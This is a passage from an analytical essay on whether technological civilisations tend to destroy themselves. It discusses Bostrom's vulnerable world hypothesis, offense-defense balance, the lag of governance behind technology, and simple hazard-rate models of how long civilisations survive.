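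### Four types of vulnerability

Easy nukes is an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction is so easy that a few people with apocalyptic motives would cause it. How easy it has to be depends on how much damage each attack does. If five people with moderate skills needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years if the same five people could make a germ that killed billions after a single release. He points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

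Reducing the number of would-be destroyers would help less than one might expect. A new weapon that lets an ordinary person kill a million people might equally let that person kill ten million, a billion or everyone alive. If each factor of ten in this range is equally likely, halving the number of would-be destroyers makes a difference of only about 7.5 per cent of the range, which spans about four factors of ten (log₁₀ 2 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.075). That fits Bostrom's rough estimate that halving their number would cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

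In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors could devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike" in an imagined Cold War where missile submarines were easy to track and launches were hard to detect, so whichever side struck first would suffer relatively little damage. Each side might then attack out of fear that the other was about to.

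In a Type-2b vulnerability, the devastation comes from many actors who each do a little damage. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours, so that ordinary driving and farming would warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of the roughly 3 degrees actually forecast. He concedes that civilisation could probably never have arisen on such a planet, since natural levels of carbon dioxide have been far higher in the past. His more realistic case involves CFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases as well as a threat to ozone. Industry might have needed far more of them, and the warming might have appeared only after a long delay.

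A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden risk in a technology that people use with good intentions and ordinary care. Bostrom imagines a particle-physics experiment that starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Analysts put the chance of this at practically nil, but they make mistakes. The designers of an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 predicted a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the yield.

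Of the four types, only Type-1 depends mainly on destruction becoming easy. Type-2a and Type-2b depend on incentives, so a species with a single government might safely own the same technology. A Type-0 experiment, if any exists, would threaten even a peaceful and well-governed species, which makes it the best candidate for a universal danger.

Vulnerabilities can also close. The easy-nukes vulnerability would close if people found an affordable way to stop the explosions from doing unacceptable damage. Bostrom's hypothesis allows for destruction's advantage to be temporary, but he leaves open the possibility that it lasts even at technological maturity, when a civilisation has nearly all the capabilities it could ever have.

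Destruction could take a temporary lead over protection by chance alone. Suppose the urn contains five weapons, each with its own antidote, and either member of a pair is equally likely to come out first. The chance that the antidote comes first in all five pairs is only about 3 per cent (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). Even if each antidote had an 80 per cent chance of coming first, the chance for all five would be about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Most species in this second case would therefore face at least one weapon before its antidote, even though antidotes usually came first.

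In practice the odds are probably worse, because people rarely design defences against threats that nobody has thought of yet. The main exceptions are general protections such as clean water, shelters and distance between settlements.

### From one species to all of them

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, goes further and argues that general intelligence itself is the source of the danger. His main subject is whether anyone should build artificial general intelligence, but he starts from biology. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for more than 450 million years without endangering themselves, while humans have acquired several ways to cause their own extinction in only about 300,000. He calls general intelligence "inherently dual-use" because he thinks every major capability it confers carries a corresponding existential risk. For example, the reasoning that produced quantum physics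 also produced nuclear arsenals.

He puts particular weight on the pace of development. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. He argues that if any intelligent species would go from civilisation to the capacity for self-destruction comparatively quickly, then general intelligence systematically undermines itself.

The argument depends almost entirely on that "if". Klotz has one interval from one species, which can't show how much such intervals vary. The interval also looks short partly because he measures it from the start of farming. Measured from the first *Homo sapiens*, it took 300,000 years to develop nuclear weapons. We also notice the horseshoe crab because it survived. Klotz acknowledges this bias and calls his evolutionary argument suggestive, not conclusive.

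He also thinks general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens its own species. Bostrom mentions some possible counterexamples, if we count evolutionary adaptations as inventions. Some social spiders have become inbred, and some flowering plants have switched to fertilising themselves. Other species have specialised so narrowly that they can't cope when their environment changes. Biologists have explored whether such adaptations help at first but later lead to extinction.

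The claim that every major capability carries an existential risk is also doubtful. Anaesthetics can kill a patient and sewers can spread disease, but there is no known way to wipe out a species with either.

A weaker and much more plausible claim is that any technological species that can work out how things function can also work out how to break them. But the same understanding helps it protect them. Klotz says the most compelling objection to his view is that intelligence could prevent extinction. He replies, in part, that intelligence seems historically to have created existential risks faster than the means to reduce them. This repeats the premise of asymmetry, and he doesn't measure either rate.

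### What happens when both sides get stronger

If attackers and defenders both double their efforts, one might expect the two increases to cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that they often don't. One of their models concerns software flaws. Attackers search for flaws to exploit, defenders search for flaws to repair, and an attacker can use only the flaws that the defenders have missed. Let N be the number of flaws, a the attacker's effort and d the defender's effort, with one unit of effort finding one flaw. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker has found is

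S = min(N, a) × (N − min(N, d)) / N.

The table below shows the results for ten flaws and equal effort on both sides. The last column, calculated from the same assumptions, gives the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw.

| Flaws found by each side | Average number known only to the attacker | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 99% |
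| 5 | 2.5 | over 99% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

At first, extra effort by both sides helps the attacker, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Later it helps the defender, who has few flaws left to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. When both armies are small, the attacker can concentrate on a weak stretch of the border, but once they are large enough, the defender can hold the whole line.

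The last column of the table is less encouraging. If one usable flaw is enough to cause a disaster, defenders get almost no benefit until they have found every flaw. The model also assumes that no new flaws appear, but a society that keeps inventing things keeps creating them. However, defenders may be able to outspend the attacker. If they find all ten flaws while the attacker finds two, the attacker has nothing to use.

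Garfinkel and Dafoe set out four conditions that together produce this pattern. A point that the defender fully covers must be safe, and the defender must eventually be able to cover every point. Until then, the attacker must be able to find gaps. Finally, an attack that fails at every point must fail as a whole.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second of these conditions. Suppose each interceptor has an even chance of destroying its target, and the defender fires two at every incoming missile. A quarter of the missiles will get through, so one will land if the attacker fires four, and a hundred will land if it fires four hundred. To do better as the numbers grew, the defender would need so many interceptors that they would get in each other's way. Adding both missiles and interceptors would therefore keep helping the attacker.

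Garfinkel and Dafoe treat their pattern as a useful starting assumption that can fail in particular cases. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work, which is a large gap when the question is a species' survival. Their result also applies only to increasing effort within one kind of conflict. New technology can start another kind, in which the attacker may again have the early advantage.

Military defence is also different from protecting people. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, note that machine guns and barbed wire shifted the balance far towards defence before the First World War, though most analysts failed to notice. Defenders could hold their trenches, but millions of soldiers died. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack.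 The states do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when offence has an intermediate advantage, because deterrence is expensive and the wars that break out are large. When offence has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be smaller and quicker.

### Where protection won

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. Edward Jenner had tested a vaccine in 1796, and in 1980 the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated. Vaccination works so well partly because it can protect a population without reaching everyone. If each infected person would infect five others in a population with no immunity, making 80 per cent of people immune cuts that to an average of one (5 × 0.2 = 1). With slightly more immunity, the disease dies out.

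That is much easier than finding every flaw in a piece of software. But no one was directing the smallpox virus, and eradicating it still took 184 years from Jenner's test. A person who wanted to cause an epidemic could choose or design a germ that existing vaccines don't stop.

Fire is an older example. One careless person could ruin much of a city, as when a fire that began in a London bakery in 1666 destroyed about 13,000 houses. Brick walls, piped water and fire brigades have since made accidents on that scale much rarer. But people had lived in cities with open fires for thousands of years before protection became this effective.

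Encryption is the clearest case of growing technical power helping the defender more than the attacker, and it rests on mathematics that any species could discover. Each extra binary digit in a secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, but adds almost no work for the defender. A key of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. However, attackers often avoid the problem by stealing the key or tricking its owner, and encrypting messages does not protect people from physical harm.

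### A lead that can be temporary

Schneier's claim that attack develops faster everywhere is therefore too strong. More plausibly, destruction often gets ahead for a while in a particular field, because people usually have to recognise a threat before they can design a defence, and then need time to cover every gap. Neither reason depends on human psychology or Earth's resources. The convergence argument requires only a temporary lead, since asymmetry means only that destruction becomes easier before protection is adequate.

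This makes asymmetry likely for a species that explores many dangerous technologies, but not certain for every species. One that explored few of them, or spread early across many distant settlements, might always have enough protection in time. In some fields, destruction could stay ahead of protection permanently, since nobody knows how to shield a planet from a thousand-tonne ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light. Humans survived thousands of years without adequate protection against fire because a fire could destroy only one city at a time, but a delay of a few decades might be too long for a weapon that could destroy the whole species.

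## Would another species' governance also fall behind?

When a weapon arrives before any adequate defence against it, a society can stay safe only by keeping people from using the weapon. The premise of lag is that governance improves more slowly than destructive power, so this restraint tends to be missing when a society needs it. Whether another species' governance would also lag depends on why ours does. Some of the causes lie in human motives, while others would affect any species that learns from experience.

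### Why human institutions fall behind

Institutions mostly learn from failures. The Titanic sank in 1912 with lifeboat places for only about half the people on board, and two years later governments agreed on a treaty that required a place for everyone. A society can't learn from a disaster that destroys it. Suppose that each serious accident with a new technology has a 10 per cent chance of destroying the society, and that regulators need five such accidents to work out good rules. The society then has about a 59 per cent chance of surviving long enough to learn them (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Its chances are much better if regulators can learn from smaller accidents first, as they did with ships.

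Rivals also gain by moving first. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. His colleagues' calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had found a 1 per cent chance of such a reaction and had needed ten more years to settle the question. The Manhattan Project's leaders would presumably have wanted to wait, but they might have tested the bomb anyway because they feared Germany would build one first.

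Even people who want the same thing are hard to restrain if each of them can act alone. If twenty well-meaning laboratories are all considering a dangerous experiment, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It doesn't require malice, so even a well-meaning species would face it.

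A treaty is the obvious remedy, but it takes time. Someone has to explain why it is needed, answer objections, negotiate the terms and set up the institutions. Bostrom notes that by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. If 190 countries each had an independent 99 per cent chance of keeping to an agreement, the chance that all of them would do so would be only about 15 per cent (0.99¹⁹⁰ ≈ 0.15). Full compliance matters most for technologies that any country could use to ruin the rest. When only a few countries have the technology, a treaty among those few may be enough.

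Finally, people often don't know what to regulate while a technology is new and easy to change, because they can't yet foresee its harms. Once the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*.

Leaded petrol shows how governance can fall behind a technology. Engineers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Some doctors warned against it within a few years, but nobody had measured what small doses did to the public. By the time researchers had strong evidence in the 1970s that low doses harmed children's intelligence, the world had hundreds of millions of cars, many of them built to run on leaded fuel. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.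 Ignorance was only part of the trouble, since doctors had warned early and companies were making money from the fuel. But any species would face the same ignorance unless it could predict the effects of its inventions.

Growth may also shorten the time available. *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, a critical reply to the researchers Wong and Bartlett, summarises their argument that civilisations grow faster and faster until crises arrive too quickly to resolve. A simple version of such growth is

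dx/dt = kx^β, with β > 1,

where x is the size of the society and k is a constant. Growth of this kind would become infinite after a finite time, so the society has to reorganise before then. The time it has left is

T = 1 / [k(β − 1)x^(β − 1)].

If β is 1.15, a society ten times larger has about 29 per cent less time (10^(−0.15) ≈ 0.71).

Wong and Bartlett expect almost every civilisation either to collapse or to settle for minimal growth. According to the reply, they underestimate a third possibility, in which growth continues with occasional reorganisation. Faster growth gives institutions less time to respond, but this is dangerous only if they don't speed up as well. Human institutions seem to have a minimum response time, because laws take months to pass and officials take years to train, but another species might respond faster or grow more slowly.

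### Human motives in Bostrom's hypothesis

Such delays could be fatal in what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which has three features. First, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states think their vital security is at stake. Third, people and states have a "wide and recognizably human distribution of motives". Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

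Their reasons might include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity about what would happen. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and couldn't be deterred by punishment. In a population of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. Few of them could do much harm today, but a weapon that anyone could make would let all of them do so.

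Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis predicts devastation only for civilisations that remain in the semi-anarchic default condition, which he defines partly by a "recognizably human" range of motives. A species with very different motives might never have been in that condition, in which case the hypothesis makes no prediction about it. Bostrom's paper concerns human policy, so extending the hypothesis to all technological species requires a separate argument that their motives would resemble ours in the relevant ways.

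How closely another species would have to resemble humans for its governance to fall behind too depends on the danger. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a small share of their income, but devastates civilisation if half the population takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt half of humanity. If people were twice as hard to tempt, so that it took 2 per cent, this would help only if the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent. So a species could be noticeably more altruistic than humans and still ruin itself through many small selfish acts.

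Goodwill helps more when the danger comes from a few powerful states. Bostrom says an arms race would be far less alarming if the rivals were as friendly as Finland and Sweden.

### Does natural selection produce rivals everywhere?

The best argument for extending the hypothesis starts from evolution. Natural selection needs only heritable differences that affect how many descendants organisms leave. It doesn't depend on DNA or anything else specific to Earth, and biologists know of no other process that produces complex organisms without a designer. Selection should therefore have shaped any species able to build machines, unless another evolved species designed it. If resources were limited, some of its ancestors must have done better than others at getting them.

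According to Nautilus, evolution by natural selection is the guiding principle of the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum's *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy*. In passages reproduced in *A Zoologist's Guide to Our Past*, he expects social, intelligent creatures with language to develop complex technology, perhaps inevitably. He also suggests that "violence may be necessary for large-scale cooperation and innovation."

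Olev Vinn, an earth scientist at the University of Tartu, applies the same idea to the survival of civilisations. Vinn (2024), in *Potential incompatibility of inherited behavior patterns with civilization*, presumes that all intelligent organisms start out with inherited behaviour that doesn't suit civilised life, such as seeking power over others of their kind. Vinn (2025), in *How to solve the problem of inherited behavior patterns*, writes that the human drives for status and resources can lead to wars and ecological crises, while curiosity can lead people to use dangerous technologies too early. He suggests that civilisations that can't solve this problem may die out soon after they develop advanced technology.

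Part of this argument is convincing, because technology changes much faster than genes do. About 400 human generations passed between the first farms and the first nuclear weapons, and only about three have passed since, too few for selection to have adapted people to nuclear weapons. Another species that accumulates knowledge would probably have the same problem, because individuals can learn a new technique in a day, but a helpful gene takes many generations to spread.

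But old instincts don't have to be aggressive. A species descended from timid grazing animals might be badly adapted to technology because it was too frightened of anything new. Vinn's evidence for the drives themselves comes from humans, and natural selection favours whatever inherited behaviour best helps a species' ancestors reproduce, which is sometimes cooperation.

Several times in the history of life on Earth, units that had once reproduced separately came to depend on one another, and conflict between them almost disappeared. Genes came together in genomes, cells in many-celled bodies, and insects in colonies whose workers seldom or never breed. A complex alien would probably have a similar history, because an organism with specialised parts can't work if the parts compete.

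But rivalry continued between these larger units. The cells in a wolf cooperate, but wolves fight other wolves. Argentine ants cooperate within enormous colonies, and in southern California those colonies fight each other along borders that run for miles. Selection can keep producing rivals at the next level up as long as more than one unit is competing there. As Hanson argued, only something like global control over reproduction would stop this.

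### The cooperation that technology requires

If another species had advanced technology, that would be a reason to doubt that it was hopelessly quarrelsome. Nobody can make a computer alone, and a species whose members robbed or killed every stranger they met would never have the mines, factories and schools that computers require. Any species that reaches dangerous technology must therefore already have a good deal of governance. Humans fit this pattern, since Vinn, drawing on work by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, notes that human societies are exceptionally cooperative compared with those of most other animals. All human societies have trade, a division of labour, and shared moral rules that third parties help to enforce.

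This argument rules out a species of pure loners, but it doesn't show that cooperation would extend far enough to prevent disaster. At its peak, the project to build the first atomic bomb employed about 130,000 people, who cooperated well to defeat other people. They were fewer than one in 10,000 of the people then alive, but controlling the bomb would require every government able to build one to cooperate.

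Whether governance falls behind therefore depends on how the smallest group that can build a weapon compares in size with the largest group that can reliably govern itself. A species that could build the weapon only by working together as a whole would also be able to control it, but if a tenth of the species were enough, ten separate groups might each build one with no agreement among them. The number of people needed to build a weapon tends to fall as knowledge becomes easier to use, so cooperation that was once wide enough may no longer be. If Kershenbaum's suggestion about violence is right, the problem is worse, because groups that learned to cooperate by fighting outsiders would have their weakest governance in relations between groups, where they most needed it.

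### Species that might keep up

Lone attackers should be much rarer in a species that lives in colonies of close kin than among humans. An ant that helps its mother reproduce passes on many of its own genes, and an attacker that destroyed its colony would destroy most copies of those genes. But lone attackers wouldn't disappear. The cells in a human body are nearly identical genetically, yet about one person in five develops cancer, in which some cells multiply at the expense of the rest. Honeybee workers eat eggs laid by other workers, so even close relatives need some policing. The species would also still face accidents and arms races between colonies.

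Close kinship might also make accidents and diseases more deadly. An article from the National Space Society, an American group promoting space settlement, argues that any species resembling humans would vary greatly in behaviour, and that some of this behaviour would help it through an ecological crisis. The same variety that produces a few people who want to destroy everything also produces people who distrust the official plan and live somewhere remote. A species of near-clones would have fewer of both, and a germ that could kill one of them could probably kill them all.

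A single dominant authority would have no rival states to race against, so its leaders could spend ten years checking whether a bomb would ignite the air. As a rough comparison, when the Chinese court ended its great ocean voyages in the 1430s, there was no rival Chinese court to continue them, whereas Columbus could take his plan to Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down. A single authority can stop a dangerous technology in the same way, though it may stop useful ones too. Lone attackers and civil wars would still be dangers, and the authority's mistakes could affect everyone.

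In a small population, the apocalyptic residual might be empty. If one individual in a million belonged to it, a species of 100,000 would have only about a 10 per cent chance of containing any such individual at a given time. Agreement would also be easier with fewer states, since two hundred states form 19,900 pairs that might quarrel and five form only ten. But two states are enough for an arms race, and a small population is easier to wipe out, perhaps with a single bomb if they all lived in one city.

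Long lives would have mixed effects on a species' governance. Individuals who lived for a thousand years would remember past disasters and live with the consequences of their own inventions, so they might be more patient with slow research. They might also hold on to outdated beliefs for centuries, and they could not rely on a tyrant dying of old age. Long life would probably reduce careless accidents, but it doesn't clearly remove any of the dangers.

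Beings that could verify each other's intentions would have less reason to start an arms race out of fear. If both sides in Bostrom's safe-first-strike example could see that neither wanted war, both could wait. Conflicts of interest would remain, though, and a state that could see an attack coming would have a strong reason to strike first. A leader's present intentions are also a poor guide to what a successor will want. Lone attackers would be easier to catch if someone were close enough to read their intentions. Accidents would be just as likely, because nobody intends them.

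Vinn (2026) argues in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?* that a hypothetical unlimited intellect, with immortality, flawless memory and perfect communion between minds, would have no use for a technological civilisation. If so, some of the minds best able to govern dangerous machines would never build any, and the convergence argument would not apply to them.

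The risks from arms races and lone attackers therefore depend heavily on how a species lives, but accidents are a danger in all these cases. The most extreme accident is Bostrom's Type-0 vulnerability, a hidden risk that even well-coordinated decision-makers would take by mistake. To avoid such an accident, a species would need better knowledge as well as better motives.

### Surveillance, world government and tyranny

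Bostrom thinks that some institutions could close the gap between technology and governance. If he is right, the lag does not come from the nature of technology itself. His most detailed proposal for policing is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software examines the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can ask for an explanation or send the police. He estimates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world income.

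The surveillance proposal depends on cheap cameras and computing, which come from the same technical progress that creates new dangers. This is evidence against a general law that governance lags behind technology, because some kinds of governance improve with technology. Bostrom thinks surveillance within states is strengthening much faster than effective government above them. Stronger states may also be more dangerous to each other. He points out that the bloodiest wars depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, drafting soldiers and spreading propaganda.

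So he adds a second remedy, a global authority able to stop any state from using a devastating technology. It could order states to dismantle their weapons, then send inspectors to check. In principle, one superpower could act as this authority if it became dominant enough. Bostrom thinks the two remedies together would protect civilisation from most of the vulnerabilities he describes.

A reliable surveillance system might come too late, because it would take many years to build and the warning before an attack might be only hours or days. A species would therefore have to build the system before seeing the danger that justified it. Bostrom considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off, though he admits that somebody could later switch it on for other purposes.

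A world government that could watch everyone could become a permanent tyranny, because it could detect every rebellion and no foreign country would exist to show its subjects an alternative. Bostrom discusses technical safeguards, such as a system that works only when several independent parties give permission, but he doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh the dangers. He also mentions that the global authority might keep nuclear weapons in case a state began to rearm despite the ban. Much of the destructive power would then still exist, and safety would depend on whoever controlled it.

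This creates an exception to the universal claim. A species that set up such a government early enough might never meet the dual-use threshold, since its ability to govern would always exceed its power to destroy itself. But if the government was brutal and nobody could ever remove it, the species would still have suffered an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković worries that surveillance could also produce the attackers it is meant to stop. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism has radicalised a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. If so, surveillance that drifts towards totalitarianism would create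 more such people, and governments would respond with more surveillance.

A small model shows when this would defeat the purpose. Let s be the share of attackers whom the police catch, and suppose that the number of would-be attackers rises in proportion to s, so that perfect surveillance would quadruple it. Compared with a world without surveillance, the number who get through is

(1 − s)(1 + 3s).

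If the police catch half of the attackers, 25 per cent more get through than before. If they catch two-thirds, the number getting through is unchanged, and if they catch 90 per cent, it falls by nearly two-thirds. Under these assumptions, partial surveillance can be worse than none, but very thorough surveillance still works.

Ćirković would rather reduce radicalisation directly, by limiting totalitarian movements and helping people to leave them. His evidence that totalitarianism is a main cause is weak, consisting mostly of a novel and general studies of totalitarian ideology. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that sought biological weapons, developed in democratic Japan. Bostrom also estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. If so, the remedy could achieve only a little, and doubling the residual would likewise do limited harm. Ćirković replies that a smaller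 residual would still provide more time, and that some attacks probably need a minimum number of people working together.

### Mapping dangerous technologies in advance

Ćirković also proposes changing how a society chooses what to invent. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as almost random and looks for protection only after a dangerous technology has been invented. He would have researchers map possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in strategy games that shows which inventions lead to which, so that they could find the dangerous branches and avoid them. He compares this to the knowledge of a good car mechanic, who doesn't know the full specification of every part but knows how the parts work together and which ones tend to fail.

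Researchers already have some of the tools needed to forecast dangerous technologies. They can survey experts, analyse patents, and combine several forecasts into one ranking. In exploratory engineering, they try to work out which devices are compatible with known physics, even if nobody can build them yet. Ćirković concedes that some dangers, such as technologies that gradually distort public debate, would be very hard to predict, but he replies that people have often been wrong about what is impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte, for example, said that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of.

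That reply is weak, because people remember the failed predictions that something was impossible and forget the correct ones. The map would also be a dual-use technology, since anyone looking for a weapon could use it to find one, and keeping it secret would lead to the same trouble that Szilard faces in Bostrom's "easy nukes" story. Still, even a partial map would make the Collingridge dilemma less severe, since people would know about some harms while they could still change course easily. It would also help with accidents, a danger that changes in motive and social structure do little to reduce. Ćirković mentions space settlement as a further help with accidents, because it would let people test risky technologies far from home, though he doesn't expect settlement soon.

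Nuclear weapons are a partial test of how much foresight helps. H. G. Wells described a war fought with atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, and Ćirković notes that the book helped inspire Szilard's idea of a chain reaction in 1933. Wells had therefore imagined the danger 31 years before the first bomb exploded, and Szilard had worked out the principle 12 years before. Szilard persuaded some physicists to keep quiet, but he also helped persuade the American government to take the bomb seriously, because he feared that Germany would get it first. A species with one government, or with minds that could verify each other's intentions, might have used those years to prepare.

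## How long can a civilisation survive once it can destroy itself?

Governments didn't use Szilard's twelve years of warning to bring the atomic bomb under control, yet humans have survived for more than eighty years since the first test. A society can therefore survive after meeting the dual-use threshold, at least for a while. Lethality, the claim that most civilisations that meet the threshold do not survive it, depends on how the risk adds up over the following centuries.

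The hazard rate is the probability of destruction per year, given survival so far. Suppose that E actors could each destroy civilisation, and that each has the same independent probability p of doing so in any given year. Civilisation gets through the year only if none of them acts, so the hazard rate is

h = 1 − (1 − p)^E.

If a million people each have a one-in-a-billion chance, the hazard rate is about 0.1 per cent. If it never changes, the chance of surviving t years is

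S(t) = (1 − h)^t ≈ e^(−ht),

which is about 37 per cent over 1,000 years but only one in 22,000 over 10,000 years. The average lifetime is 1/h, or 1,000 years.

### Two models of biological attack

The physician Sotos (2018) uses this formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* to estimate how long civilisations last. His model's two inputs are E, the number of people, groups or states that control some means of ending civilisation, and P, the chance that each will use it in a given year, whether from malice, folly or accident. He counts a civilisation as ended when it can no longer communicate across interstellar space, which could happen well short of extinction.

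Sotos puts E at about 2 for Earth today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. Civilisation would then have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years if each leader had about a 0.035 per cent chance of destroying it in any year. Biotechnology could make E far larger, because a germ that spreads by itself needs no missiles or heavy industry. To estimate roughly how many people might one day have the skills, Sotos searched a medical database for papers on genetic techniques and found nearly 180,000 authors who had published at least five in eight years. He adds that far fewer people engineer organisms today.

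He expects other evolved species to face the same danger. Evolution requires passing information to the next generation, and no process for doing so is perfect, so creatures that want to live will try to correct the errors. Whatever lets them cure an inherited disease also lets them cause one. This is a good argument that the danger extends to other species, because it starts from something all evolved life must share, but it assumes that a species will become skilled enough to make a weapon that spreads.

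In Sotos's main example, a million actors each have a one-in-a-billion chance per year of destroying their civilisation, as in the calculation above. About half the surviving civilisations fall silent every 700 years. After 80 such periods, or 56,000 years, only about one in 10²⁴ is still communicating (0.5⁸⁰ ≈ 10⁻²⁴). Sotos puts the number of stars in the visible universe at roughly 10²⁴, so with these values self-destruction could account for the whole Great Filter. Hanson had doubted that self-destruction could happen regularly enough for that, but in Sotos's model even a small yearly risk, if it persists, eventually destroys almost every civilisation.

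A 2013 model by Cooper, which Sotos summarises, assumes much more frequent attacks. In the model, the population starts at ten billion and grows by 2 per cent a year, and each person has a one-in-ten-million chance each year of releasing a germ that kills about half the population. Cooper counted the species as extinct when fewer than 4,000 people remained, which took 8,000 years on average.

That is surprisingly long, since those figures imply about a thousand attacks in the first year. If every attack ended civilisation, as in Sotos's model, it would last about nine hours on average. But an attack that kills half the population also kills half the potential attackers. A population growing by 2 per cent a year doubles in about 35 years, so births would roughly replace the dead once attacks came 35 years apart. By that arithmetic, the population would settle at around 300,000 until an unlucky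 run of attacks wiped it out. So few people probably could not keep gene laboratories running, in which case the attacks would stop.

### The assumptions behind one in 10²⁴

Sotos's result depends mainly on the assumption that the risk never falls. He acknowledges that E and P would change in a real civilisation, but doubts that defences would end the danger. If living things have weak points that allow a million attacks, and each takes a year to counter, the danger lasts a million years. The risk could still fall during that time, since a society that had already countered 900,000 attacks would presumably have become quicker at it. The risk could also rise. Sotos calculates that if the number of capable actors grew by 1 per cent a year, a median lifetime of 600 years would shrink to about 190.

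Sotos also assumes that the actors behave independently. Suppose instead that the million people are harmless in ordinary years, but that once in 100,000 years, on average, a crisis gives each of them a one-in-10,000 chance of acting. Each person's average yearly chance is still one in a billion. But about a hundred of them would act in the same crisis, and civilisation can end only once, so the hazard rate drops to about 0.001 per cent a year. The chance of surviving 10,000 years rises from one in 22,000 to about 90 per cent. People's motives are probably correlated to some extent, because wars and ideologies affect many people at once. But Sotos points out that a single capable person who was certain to act would end civilisation immediately, however harmless everyone else was.

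Finally, he gives every civilisation the same parameter values. If one in a hundred had a hazard rate a hundred times lower, about 57 per cent of those safer civilisations, or about one in 175 of all civilisations, would still be communicating after 56,000 years. Von Hoerner's "exception or two in a billion", if safe enough, would also rule out a filter that only one civilisation in 10²⁴ passes.

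The 56,000-year figure follows from the values and assumptions that Sotos chose. Nobody has observed a civilisation's hazard rate.

### If the risk falls

Let the hazard rate start at h and fall by a fraction g each year. Added up over all future years, the hazard rates come to about h/g, and the chance of lasting survival is about

S = e^(−h/g).

The table shows the results for a risk that starts at 1 per cent a year.

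| Yearly fall in the hazard rate | Time for it to halve | Chance of lasting survival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 82% |
| 2% | 35 years | 61% |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% |
| 0.5% | 139 years | 14% |
| 0% | never | 0% |

A civilisation's chance of lasting survival, e^(−h/g), depends only on the ratio of its starting annual risk, h, to the rate at which that risk falls each year, g. Sotos's civilisations, which start at a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting survival if that risk fell by 0.1 per cent a year. If all civilisations follow the same path, most of them die when h/g is greater than about 0.69, because e^(−0.69) is about a half. A risk that starts at 1 per cent a year would therefore have to fall by more than about 1.4 per cent a year for most of them to survive.

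Even a risk that keeps falling can make eventual destruction certain. Suppose the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and takes 100 years to halve, then 200 years to halve again, then 400, and so on. The chance of surviving t years is 100/(100 + t), which slowly approaches zero. About one civilisation in 10,000 would still exist after a million years. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows that, in general, lasting survival is possible only if the annual risks, added up over all future time, come to a finite total.

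Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, also expects the number of survivors to decline slowly. He argues that the number of species that survive n existential threats falls roughly as an inverse power of n, as does the number of scientists who publish n papers. If that power is 2, about one species in a million survives a thousand threats. If each threat independently killed one species in ten, fewer than one in 10⁴⁵ would survive that many.

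Peacock's evidence is an analogy with published papers, golf tournaments and the victories of fighter pilots. Nobody has counted how many threats other species survive. If every threat were equally deadly to every species, the number of surviving species would fall exponentially with each further threat. The numbers would probably be closer to his pattern if species became better at surviving with practice, or differed greatly in toughness from the start.

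### Does growth make a society safer?

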